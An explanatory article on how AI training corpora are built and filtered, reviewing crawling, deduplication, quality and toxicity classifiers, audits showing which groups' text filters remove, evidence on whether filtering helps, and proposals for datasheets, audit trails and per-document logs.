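# Recording, Tracing and Appealing What Goes into AI Training Data

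## How does a web page get into a training corpus, or get left out?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They split the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and measure the corpus by counting them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 23.8 trillion tokens for the main training run of Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection. That is more than any staff could read, so programs choose the text.

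Each such choice is a curation decision, in which a person or program puts text into a corpus, keeps it out, or changes how often the developer uses it. In principle, a developer could record these decisions, and an outsider could look them up and challenge them. How practical this is depends on how the programs work.

### The crawl

Many developers start from an archive of web pages that someone else has collected. The best known belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, has been crawling the web since 2007. A crawler is a program that visits pages, saves copies and follows their links to other pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one crawl fetched 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report, which Common Crawl cites, found that 64% of the 47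 language models it examined had used some filtered version of Common Crawl's data.

Common Crawl's archive is an uneven sample of the web. In Allison's *URL seeds?* (2024), a thread on the organisation's mailing list, Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel explained that the crawler takes a quota of pages from each registered domain. The quota depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. Common Crawl (2026) admits that this makes it hard to work out how much of any one site the archive holds.

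Suppose a residents' group in a small town wants to save the local swimming pool. It posts a 600-word article on its own website, with a bulleted list of objections to the council's plan and some photographs of posters. Few other sites link to the site, so its quota is small, but the crawler takes the article anyway.

### The filters

The first program extracts the text from the page's code and discards menus, footers and advertisements. It also loses the words on the posters, since they exist only as pictures. Extractors differ in what they lose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Reflection wrote its own because open-source extractors often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

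A language identifier then predicts the page's language and attaches a confidence score. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open dataset built from 99 Common Crawl archives and 14 other sources, with a threshold of 0.65 for accepting a page as English. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, sets the threshold at 0.5. If the pool is in Wales and the article is full of Welsh names, the page might score 0.6, which would be high enough for CuraWeb but too low for TxT360.

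The next step filters out web addresses on a blocklist, meant mainly for pornography and spam. The TxT360 team tested an existing list of 4.6 million domains on 903 million addresses. It checked the 24 domains with the most matches and found that six should not have been on the list. A group whose domain is wrongly listed loses all its pages from the corpus, whatever they contain.

Rule-based filters check the form of the text. The usual rules, many of which date back to DeepMind's Gopher model, drop pages of 50 words or fewer, pages where nine lines in ten start with a bullet point, and pages where too few of the characters are letters. The pool article passes, but the group's 40-word notice of a public meeting is too short.

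Deduplication removes copies. Exact deduplication compares a short fingerprint of each text. Fuzzy deduplication looks for pages that share many of the same word sequences and keeps one page from each cluster. Choosing which page to keep is a curation decision. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a model that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained largely on TxT360, describes a preference for hand-picked sources over Common Crawl pages and for newer documents over older ones. So if the local newspaper reprints the pool article a week later, the group's own page may drop out while its words stay in under the newspaper's address. A search of the corpus for the group's domain would then find nothing. Deduplication can also match pages wrongly, and Reflection accepted some false matches in exchange for speed.

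These steps remove very large amounts of text. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages, and exact deduplication left 97 billion documents. Reflection then sorted the documents by subject and filtered each subject separately. The table shows what remained, in trillions of tokens, for ordinary English pages and for English, mathematics, science and code pages together. It leaves out non-English pages, which went through a similar but separate pipeline.

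| Stage in the Beam pipeline | English web | Dropped | All four subjects | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After exact deduplication and sorting | 100.8 | – | 111.0 | – |
| After fuzzy deduplication | 47.0 | 53.4% | 52.7 | 52.6% |
| After rule-based filters | 14.9 | 68.3% | 19.5 | 63.0% |
| After quality classifiers | 6.7 | 55.0% | 9.7 | 50.0% |

About 7% of the English tokens were left at the end. TxT360 counts documents instead, and its pipeline begins before any deduplication, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Of every 100 page captures, 97 yielded usable text and 44 were identified as English. The blocklist removed only 0.25 of those. The rules reduced the number to 20, exact deduplication to 17, and fuzzy deduplication across all the archives to 2.35. *K2-V2* reports that about 6.4 billion documents and 3.5 trillion words remained. Common Crawl had saved the same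 pages in many different years, so most of what the last step removed was extra copies of pages that TxT360 kept. The rules and the classifiers, however, can remove a text altogether.

### The quality classifier

A quality classifier is a model that scores each document by how closely it resembles text its designers chose as good. *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture by Held, a former member of the data team for Meta's Llama models, traces early versions back to GPT-2's corpus, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish that corpus from ordinary Common Crawl pages, then kept the Common Crawl pages that the classifier misclassified as part of the Reddit selection.

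Today a large language model usually supplies the examples that a smaller model learns from. Reflection's staff wrote a prompt describing what counts as a good page and gave it to a strong model, the judge. They checked the judge against a small set of pages that people had picked and labelled by hand, many of them awkward cases such as well-written text on a taboo subject. Agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The judge then labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not. A much smaller and cheaper model learned to reproduce those labels and scored the rest. At Meituan, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a small model on the result. Their pool at that point held 39.1 billion documents, so roughly one in 78,000 was used as an example.

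Nobody looks at the pool article during this process, because people read only samples. Before adopting a rule, Reflection's staff inspected a sample of the pages it would remove. They can judge a rule's overall behavior from a few thousand pages, but there is almost no chance that the sample includes any particular page.

A page's quality score depends a great deal on whose classifier produces it, according to Reflection's own figures. The company tested two widely used open classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on pages its judge had labelled. Given one page the judge would keep and one it would drop, Reflection's classifier put them in the right order about 95% of the time, compared with 66% for FineWeb-Edu and 60% for DCLM. Guessing would give 50%. The test favours Reflection, since its classifier had learned from the same judge and FineWeb-Edu was built specifically to find educational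 pages. Still, the gap suggests that these classifiers are not all measuring a single property called "quality", and a page near the top of one ranking can be much lower in another.

The program drops any document that scores below a set threshold. Reflection divided its English pages into twenty tiers of equal token volume and kept the top nine. It chose nine mostly because of the size of the training run, rather than what was in the ninth or tenth tier. Keeping three tiers gave the best results in small experiments, and keeping six did in the largest ones. The real run would be much larger and need more text, so the team chose broader coverage. If the pool article landed in the eighth tier, it was included because Beam is big, and the company might well have left it out of a smaller model's training data even with the same classifier.

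### Mixture weights

Developers also assign mixture weights to the text that passes every filter, which set how often the model is trained on each part of the corpus. In Beam's training run, the average English web token was used 1.51 times, the average code token 2.32 times, and the average multilingual web token 0.71 times. More than a quarter of the multilingual web text that passed the filters therefore never reached the model.

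Weights can also differ from page to page. TxT360 used the number of copies found during deduplication as a rough sign of a page's quality. *K2-V2* gives a Common Crawl page with two to five duplicates a weight of 3, and a page with more than a thousand a weight of 10. A few reposts of the pool article on other sites would therefore triple its weight. The team calls duplication only an indirect indicator of quality, and its analysis found that clusters of a thousand or more copies were usually boilerplate such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. These clusters make up less than 0.01% of the mixture, so their extra weight did little harm. A classifier had more influence. It picked out about 22% of the documents as the best of the web, and these supply nearly half of the English web text in the training mixture.

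### Four levels of decision

The pool article could have been lost at four levels. At the source level, someone chose which crawls to use, how many pages to take from each domain and which domains to block. At the rule level, someone chose the filters, the judge's prompt and the thresholds. At the document level, a program applied those rules to the page. At the mixture level, the weight could make the page count three times or not at all.

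People complain about individual documents being included or left out, but the cause is usually a filtering rule applied to the whole collection. The best evidence for this comes from Li and colleagues, who ran two versions of the rule-based filters over the same 39.1 billion documents. The traditional rules kept 12.7 billion. The second version deleted five rules, loosened three more and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. It kept 34.2 billion documents, 21.5 billion more than the first. A later classifier removed 11 billion of the 34.2 billion, so not all of the additional pages ended up in the corpus. Similarly, *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the traditional rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the mathematics, science and code pages that Reflection chose to keep.

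If the residents' group found out that a rule had dropped its article, and Reflection agreed to put it back, Beam's training run would gain some 800 tokens, about one part in 30 billion. This would have no effect on the model, and every other campaign page with the same features would still be missing. If the group has a complaint worth pursuing, it is that the rule discards pages like its own as low quality. There is evidence on whether filters remove the work of some kinds of writer more often than others.

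Some complaints are about a single page, whose text the extractor may have garbled or which fuzzy deduplication may have matched to something unrelated. The point about rules also fits one kind of complainant much better than the other.

### Who complains, and what they could ask for

Some people find that a developer used their text and want it removed. Publishers have sent Common Crawl so many such legal requests that it now publishes a registry of them. A novelist who objects to the use of a novel has a claim to that particular work, even if removing it would leave the model unchanged.

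Others find that their text was dropped or never collected, and want it included. Many are businesses that hope chatbots will mention them. In 2026 Common Crawl published a free guide to help them check whether the crawlers that collect AI training data can reach their sites. Others want to support a particular language, and Common Crawl's Web Languages project adds links that volunteers contribute to the list from which the crawl starts. The pool campaigners would also want their text included if they care that models are trained on more than council press releases about public swimming pools.

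Deduplication and opt-outs can together remove a text that its authors wanted included. Suppose the newspaper that reprinted the pool article opts out of AI training, and the developer applies the opt-out after deduplication. Deduplication has already removed the group's page as a duplicate of the newspaper's, so the opt-out removes the only remaining copy.

What either side can do depends on documenting, tracing and contesting. Documenting means recording a corpus's sources, rules and thresholds, and the reasons for them. Tracing means finding out what happened to a given text. Contesting means challenging a decision before someone who must answer and can change it. Published reports, the source of the figures above, already document a fair amount, but they help much less with tracing. Reflection's training data links every stretch of tokens to its source document, so the company could look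 up a page that got in. The residents' group's page may have been dropped at any of half a dozen steps, and a description of the rules will not show which one.

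## Whose text do the filters remove?

Outsiders can measure how a filter treats different groups' text even if they cannot trace any single page. Auditors collect text whose authors or subjects they can identify, run a copy of the filter over it, and compare how much of each group's text it removes. This works only for filters that developers have published or described well enough to rebuild. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filtering only in general terms. The audits therefore cover public filters, and commercial companies' private filters may behave differently.

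### Filters meant to remove harmful text

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters. They took five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive, each of about 103,000 English documents, and used software to find people's names and match them to Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. This gave them the person's gender and origin for about 128,000 mentions per sample. Two thirds of the mentions were of Western men. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

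Two of the filters are word lists. The Shutterstock list is mainly sexual vocabulary, and the Hatebase list is mainly slurs. Three other filters are toxicity classifiers, which score text for abusive language. The last two are quality classifiers that the researchers modeled on the one used for GPT-3. One uses Wikipedia as its example of good text, and the other uses pages that Reddit users had linked to. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

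| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
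| Quality, Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The paper concludes that the harm filters systematically remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The figures support this for the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check, but barely for Perspective, where the largest gap is 0.02 percentage points. Occupation is part of the explanation. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not in the top five for Western women overall. A developer may have good reason to remove those pages, but doing so still leaves fewer mentions of women in the corpus.

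The harm filters also differ in what they flag. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The quality classifiers were more likely to keep a sentence that a harm filter had flagged than an average sentence. The Wikipedia version kept 90.5% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, while the Reddit version kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. A developer therefore cannot defend a quality filter of this kind as a safety measure.

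These numbers cover people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and only as subjects of the text. They may also understate the effect of word lists, because the study counted flagged sentences, whereas some developers discard a whole document if it contains one listed word.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, looked at words for identities as well as names. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence about how clinicians examine warts, which a toxicity classifier had marked for removal. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so that percentage is not the filters' general error rate.

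The same study reports that the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people. According to the paper, these rates apply only to sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about Central Americans. Even that description is hard to reconcile with the data, because the four filters' rates for men add up to about 77%, and they would total at least 100% if every sentence had triggered at least one of the four. Comparing the filters is safer. The other three each flagged 8.1% or less of the sentences mentioning Central Americans.

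### The blocklist and African American English

Concern about the Shutterstock list goes back to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4, an early web corpus. C4's builders had dropped any document containing a word on the list. Comparing versions of C4 with and without this step showed that it removed 30 million of 395 million documents. These made up about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

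Much of the lost text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the 16 clusters that were largely sexual held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list includes the word "sex", so if the residents' article about the swimming pool mentions changing rooms for each sex, this filter removes it. Among documents that mentioned an identity, those that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these excluded documents and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, so most of the sample was the kind of text the blocklist's users wanted to remove.

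The study's best-known result is that the blocklist removed documents in some dialects far more often than in others. A classifier built from 60 million tweets and US census data labelled each document with the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

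Later work casts doubt on the labels. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the dialect, to read 1,054 texts from C4 that the same classifier had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was barely confident (a probability of 0.5 to 0.6), but in only 23% of those where it was most confident (above 0.9). Many of the texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The 42% is a removal rate for documents that the classifier labels African American English, so the rate for the real dialect could be higher or lower. The direction of the finding has better support. Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and found every feature less often in C4 after the blocklist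 was applied than before.

They also tested 16 newer filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to what the paper calls White Mainstream English. This result needs caution too, because the team chose the test documents with the same classifier, at confidence levels where the native speakers had recognised the dialect least often. Average scores also do not show how many documents would fall below a real threshold.

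Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on text of known origin: interview transcripts, song lyrics and tweets. Most filters scored the transcripts highest. Since few such transcripts are online, they suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, a fairer filter would do little for speakers whose everyday language the crawler never collects.

### Who wrote the page

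A different worry is that quality classifiers favor the writing of privileged people. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and colleagues, tested a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter on articles from high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as good if the school was in a wealthier, more educated or more urban area.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to the web at large. They found 10.3 million websites with a page where the owners describe themselves, and extracted their interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site.

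Topic had the strongest effect on the quality scores. Using the GPT-3-style classifier to drop the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38% of the pages by news correspondents. A classifier trained on Reddit links gave high scores to game developers and software engineers. The scores largely reflect how closely a page resembles the subjects covered by the classifier's examples. A set of common rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from sites about women's fashion, many of which consist of product names and pictures.

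The evidence on wealth is mixed. Lucy and colleagues found a small but statistically significant link between an occupation's prestige and its quality scores, but no significant link between scores and a country's gross domestic product. This is compatible with the newspaper study, which compared neighbourhoods rather than countries, but it suggests that filters do not simply favour the rich. Nearly every filter also removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even among pages on the same topic. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations have editors and budgets.

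Geography mattered most for the filters that identify English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the gap comes from subject matter, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a single low-scoring cluster about equipment. But Asian pages scored lowest on every language filter even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some pages mixed English with another language, while others were entirely in English but contained names or places that led to errors in identifying the language.

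For other languages, researchers have more often measured what the corpora contain than what the filters removed. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labelled pages in Hugging Face's FineWeb corpora by region and cultural topic, and found that the amount of text differed more than a hundredfold between regions. That gap reflects both the filters and the unevenness of the web itself. *propella-1* (2026) compared text in six European languages that had gone through the same pipeline, and found different mixes of quality, commercial content and page type. It attributes most of this to real differences in what is on the web in each language, and warns that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

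### Three ways an exclusion can be wrong

A difference in removal rates does not by itself make any exclusion wrong. People who object to a filter may have one of three complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

One complaint is that the classifier misapplies the developer's standard, for example by dropping a page that any teacher would call educational when the developer wants educational pages. To measure how often this happens, auditors can ask people to apply the written standard to a random sample of dropped pages and count the disagreements. They can also edit a page in a way that the standard treats as irrelevant and see whether the classifier's decision changes.

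In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Three classifiers that score educational value gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. At the FineWeb-Edu classifier's usual threshold of 3 out of 5, either 6% or 7% of pages were rejected before the rewrite and accepted after it (the paper gives both figures). An author's page can therefore be left out of the corpus because of its presentation alone. The exact share is uncertain because the rewriting model may have changed more than style.

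The two researchers also had students score 100 pages using the same instructions given to the labelling model. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The sample favoured pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on other pages. Still, it suggests that the labels used to train the classifier contained errors, which training the classifier more carefully would not remove.

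Another complaint is that the standard is a poor proxy for usefulness. Even if the classifier finds educational pages well, a model trained on a broader mix may be better. The way to test this is to train models that differ only in whether their training data includes the disputed text, then compare them on tasks that matter to users.

The choice of tasks can decide the result. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes hiding questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GSM8K, in a large set of web documents. The DCLM quality classifier ranked all of them in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that 5% makes any leaked test question about 20 times as common in the training data. Some of the improvement in test scores after filtering may therefore come from the model having seen the answers. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests contain little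 or no African American Language, so they would not detect its loss from the training data.

The last complaint is that the standard is unfair, which can be true even if the classifier applies it accurately and the model improves. A preference for text that reads like an encyclopaedia might raise the model's exam scores while removing most of what people write about their own neighbourhoods. Removal rates by group are initial evidence of unfairness, provided auditors allow for differences in topic and length, as Lucy and colleagues did. To make a convincing case, auditors would also need to show that the removal hurts someone, for example because the model then serves that group badly, and that another rule would meet the developer's aims with a smaller gap in removal rates. Most of the audits don't go beyond removal rates, but Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues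 in which filtering out identity terms made models worse for the communities concerned.

Inclusion is not always a benefit. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the African American Language that remained in C4 inappropriate for a model to produce, although they often disagreed with one another. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather not have their text included at all. Measurements can help people judge fairness, but people still have to decide which differences matter.

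### Does filtering make models better?

The obvious defence of excluding text is that it is technically necessary, because junk in the corpus makes the model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests this directly by comparing training on filtered text with training on unfiltered text.

They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, a filter against repetition kept 45.3%, and a filter requiring common English words such as "the" and "with" kept 50.4%. The rules used to build RefinedWeb, a well-known corpus, kept 13%. The full DCLM pipeline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. The researchers then trained models of various sizes on each version for many passes and measured how well each model predicted text from three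 other datasets. One was a filtered web corpus and another was a collection of educational pages, so the test should, if anything, have favoured filtering.

With little computing power, training on the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), seemed unlikely ever to do better with the pool than with the four looser filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better with the pool than with any of the five filtered versions. One reason is that a model runs out of new things to learn from a small filtered set. To test whether DCLM had lost only because it kept so little text, 2.1% of the pool, the researchers gave it 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. It still did worse than the pool and the looser filters.

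The team also took extra web pages, shuffled the words in each, and mixed them into the pool. Small models did worse with the shuffled pages. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as text in the original pool. Even then, the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", and a large enough model can learn from that without learning to write scrambled sentences.

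Filtering ought to help when text is wrong rather than messy, and the paper gives a simple formula for this. Imagine that a model answers a question by a vote among the relevant passages in its training data. Let *p* be the share of the vote for the right answer, *b* the fraction of right passages that the filter keeps, and *a* the fraction of wrong ones it keeps. The improvement from filtering is then

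−log(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*).

This is positive only if *a* is smaller than *b*, that is, if the filter keeps wrong passages at a lower rate than right ones. If *p* is 0.92, a perfect filter gains about 0.08. A harsh filter that keeps 2% of the wrong passages and 1% of the right ones loses about the same amount. When the researchers searched Common Crawl for passages related to exam questions in four subjects, supporting passages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. On topics like these, a filter can help only a little and could do harm. The results might differ for subjects full of rumour or propaganda.

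Developers still have reason to filter for now, because the larger the pool, the more training the unfiltered version needs before it outperforms the filtered one. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, but about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion tokens. For the full 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in their source, the researchers estimate that training on everything would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest known training runs near 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The estimate extrapolates from pools at least 24,000 times smaller, and it does not cover newer model designs or training after the main run.

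The case for filtering is strong at present budgets, because a developer that can train on only a fraction of the web does better to choose that fraction than to take whatever comes. Reflection's experiments fit this pattern, since the best number of quality tiers rose with the size of the run. Filters may also serve purposes that prediction scores do not measure, such as keeping out abuse and private information, but the evidence there is less settled. Stranisci and colleagues cite a finding that toxicity filtering makes models less likely to produce unsafe text but lowers their test scores. Mohri and colleagues cite an argument that models trained on toxic text are easier to correct afterwards.

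A developer can still defend removing a page on roughly the grounds that, with its budget, the page was worth less to it than the pages it kept. This is a narrower claim than saying the page would have harmed the model. The developer can support it with results from its own experiments, and the answer can change from one model to the next. Those results can justify how much text was removed, but not which pages, since classifiers disagree about which ones should go.

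Some good text is lost because removing whole documents is simpler than removing parts of them. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, acknowledges that its rules discard a whole document when any one threshold is exceeded, even if most of the text is good. It says that filtering by sentence or paragraph could save the good parts but would complicate the pipeline.

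## What would a record of every decision contain?

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known proposal for documenting training data, and is older than most large language models. It recommends that every dataset come with a datasheet, in which the dataset's creators answer standard questions about how they made it and what others should use it for. The idea comes from electronics, where even the simplest component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

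The questions come in seven groups. Motivation covers who made the dataset, why, and who paid for it. Composition covers what the dataset contains, what is missing and whether it identifies people. Collection covers how the creators got the data and whether the people concerned knew and consented. The other groups are preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

Suppose a developer dropped the pool article and published a thorough datasheet. The developer would have answered preprocessing questions about whether it removed any items, kept the raw data and made its software available. From this, the residents' group might learn that the developer drops pages made up mostly of bullet points, and suspect that the article's list of objections was the problem. The group could not confirm this, because the datasheet covers the whole dataset and the article might equally have failed at another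 step.

Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets to track a dataset's provenance or versions, or to prove what it contains. They also advise against automating datasheets, because the main aim is to make creators think about their choices. Nobody can think through those choices for billions of pages one by one.

A datasheet also depends on what people are willing to write in it. When the researchers tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid those about law and ethics, which were originally in a separate section. The researchers moved these questions into the other sections and, after feedback from lawyers, replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar pattern in public datasets, whose documentation was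 fullest on uses and motivation and thinnest on collection and processing, which anyone tracing a page would need.

### What gets lost when people repackage data

Even simple facts about a dataset can get lost as people copy it and combine it with others. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

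The auditors first gathered every licence that the hosting sites and academic papers listed for a dataset. They then looked for one that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They recorded its type and whether it allows commercial use, requires credit or requires derived works to carry the same terms. Finally, they noted other facts that a cautious legal team might want, such as the original source of the text. The table compares their findings with what three hosting sites listed.

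| Share of datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site lists no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site and auditors agree | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site is too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Site is wrong, where it lists a licence | 33% | 54% | 14% |

The first three rows are the paper's own figures, and the last follows from its counts. The last row matters because the headline error rates combine missing licences with wrong ones. In *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, an MIT News article on the journal version, Zewe reports that about 50% of datasets had errors. In the 2023 counts, missing licences make up between 74% and 91% of the disagreements, depending on the site. Even the "too permissive" row includes datasets for which the site listed nothing and the auditors found a restriction. Wrong labels are a smaller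 problem overall, but a developer who relied on a licence listed at Hugging Face would have been misled more often than not. The auditors attribute the wrong labels to contributors often mistaking the licence on the code for a licence on the data.

The auditors still found no licence for 31% of the datasets. Nor do their findings settle anyone's rights, since they recorded what creators claimed, and many creators had compiled text that other people wrote. To establish where the text came from, volunteers went through about 500 academic papers. That was feasible for 1,858 datasets, most of which had a paper behind them, but it would be hopeless for a web crawl. Developers need to record provenance when they collect the text, because they will not be able to reconstruct it later. (The Initiative has also studied the restrictions that websites place on crawlers.)

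### Recording who decided

A datasheet goes out of date as soon as someone changes a threshold. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail, a time-ordered record that software and staff add to as the work goes on. The paper presents it partly as a way to meet legal duties such as the EU AI Act's logging rule for high-risk AI systems.

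Software records technical events, such as the registration of a new dataset version or the start of a training run, and people record three types of decision. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A waiver allows an exception to the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches that something is true, for example that the licences are in order. The entry for each decision includes the person responsible, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents.

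The trail is append-only, so nobody is supposed to change or delete an old entry. To make tampering visible, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from any piece of data. The common SHA-256 function, for example, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash, so if someone edits an old entry, an auditor who recomputes its hash will find that it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

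A developer that controls the whole log could still change an entry undetected by recomputing every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger versions, in which each writer signs their entries or the developer deposits hashes with an outside timestamping service. The outside copy would expose a complete rewrite because the recomputed hashes would not match it.

For pretraining, the main training run on web text, the framework calls for a record of the source and terms of each component of the corpus, the deduplication and filtering policies, the resulting dataset versions, and the approvals and waivers behind them. It does not call for a record of each document. This level of detail suits the decisions that affect the most text. If Reflection kept such a record, it would include the decision to keep nine quality tiers, who made it and why, and the residents' group could dispute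 the reason. But the group still would not know whether its article was in the ninth tier or the tenth, or had never reached the classifier.

There is little evidence that audit trails work in practice. The team built a small open-source library that logs events from common fine-tuning and deployment tools, which shows that logging is easy. They have not tried it on a pretraining corpus, and they leave the question of whether such records change anyone's behaviour to future field experiments.

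### One record per document

A record for each document would fill the gap. In the design below, each record takes 88 bytes, roughly one line of text.

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 32 | Identifies the exact text after extraction |
| URL identifier | 8 | Lets someone look up a page by its address |
| Crawl identifier | 4 | Shows which crawl fetched the page |
| Pipeline version | 2 | Points to the software and thresholds in use |
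| Ten filter scores | 40 | Four bytes each, for example for language confidence |
| Deciding rule | 2 | Gives the rule that dropped the page, or a code for "kept" |

The group would search by address, because it cannot reproduce the content hash without the developer's text extractor. With eight-byte identifiers, about 250 pairs among 97 billion addresses would share an identifier by chance, but the content hash would distinguish them. The group could then use the code for the deciding rule to look up who approved the rule, and why, in the audit trail.

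Reflection had 97 billion documents left after exact deduplication. A log with an 88-byte entry for each document would take about 8.5 terabytes. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the well-known FineWeb corpus as 44 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens. The log would be less than a fifth of that size, so storage is not a good reason to go without one.

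The log also needs to identify which page was kept when a duplicate was removed, so that the group can find out if the newspaper's reprint displaced its page. An extra eight bytes could do this. The log should cover exact duplicates too, which means recording all 245 billion raw pages. With both changes it would take 23.5 terabytes, about half the size of FineWeb.

Computing the scores may cost more than storing them. Once a page fails one filter, developers usually don't run the rest, so most of its ten scores would be blank. The group might then win its argument about Welsh names and the language identifier, but the quality classifier could still drop the article. This would happen often. At Meituan, a later classifier removed about a third of what the loosened rules had let through. For a complete record, the developer has to run every filter on every page, even after one filter has rejected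 it.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a report from the company Essential AI, gives an idea of the computing required. Its team labelled 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. As at Reflection, the team trained a small model, with 500 million parameters, on a large model's labels. The small model took about 90,000 GPU-hours to label the whole set, or one week on 512 chips. At the same rate, 97 billion documents would take about 370,000 GPU-hours. Simpler filters need far less computing.

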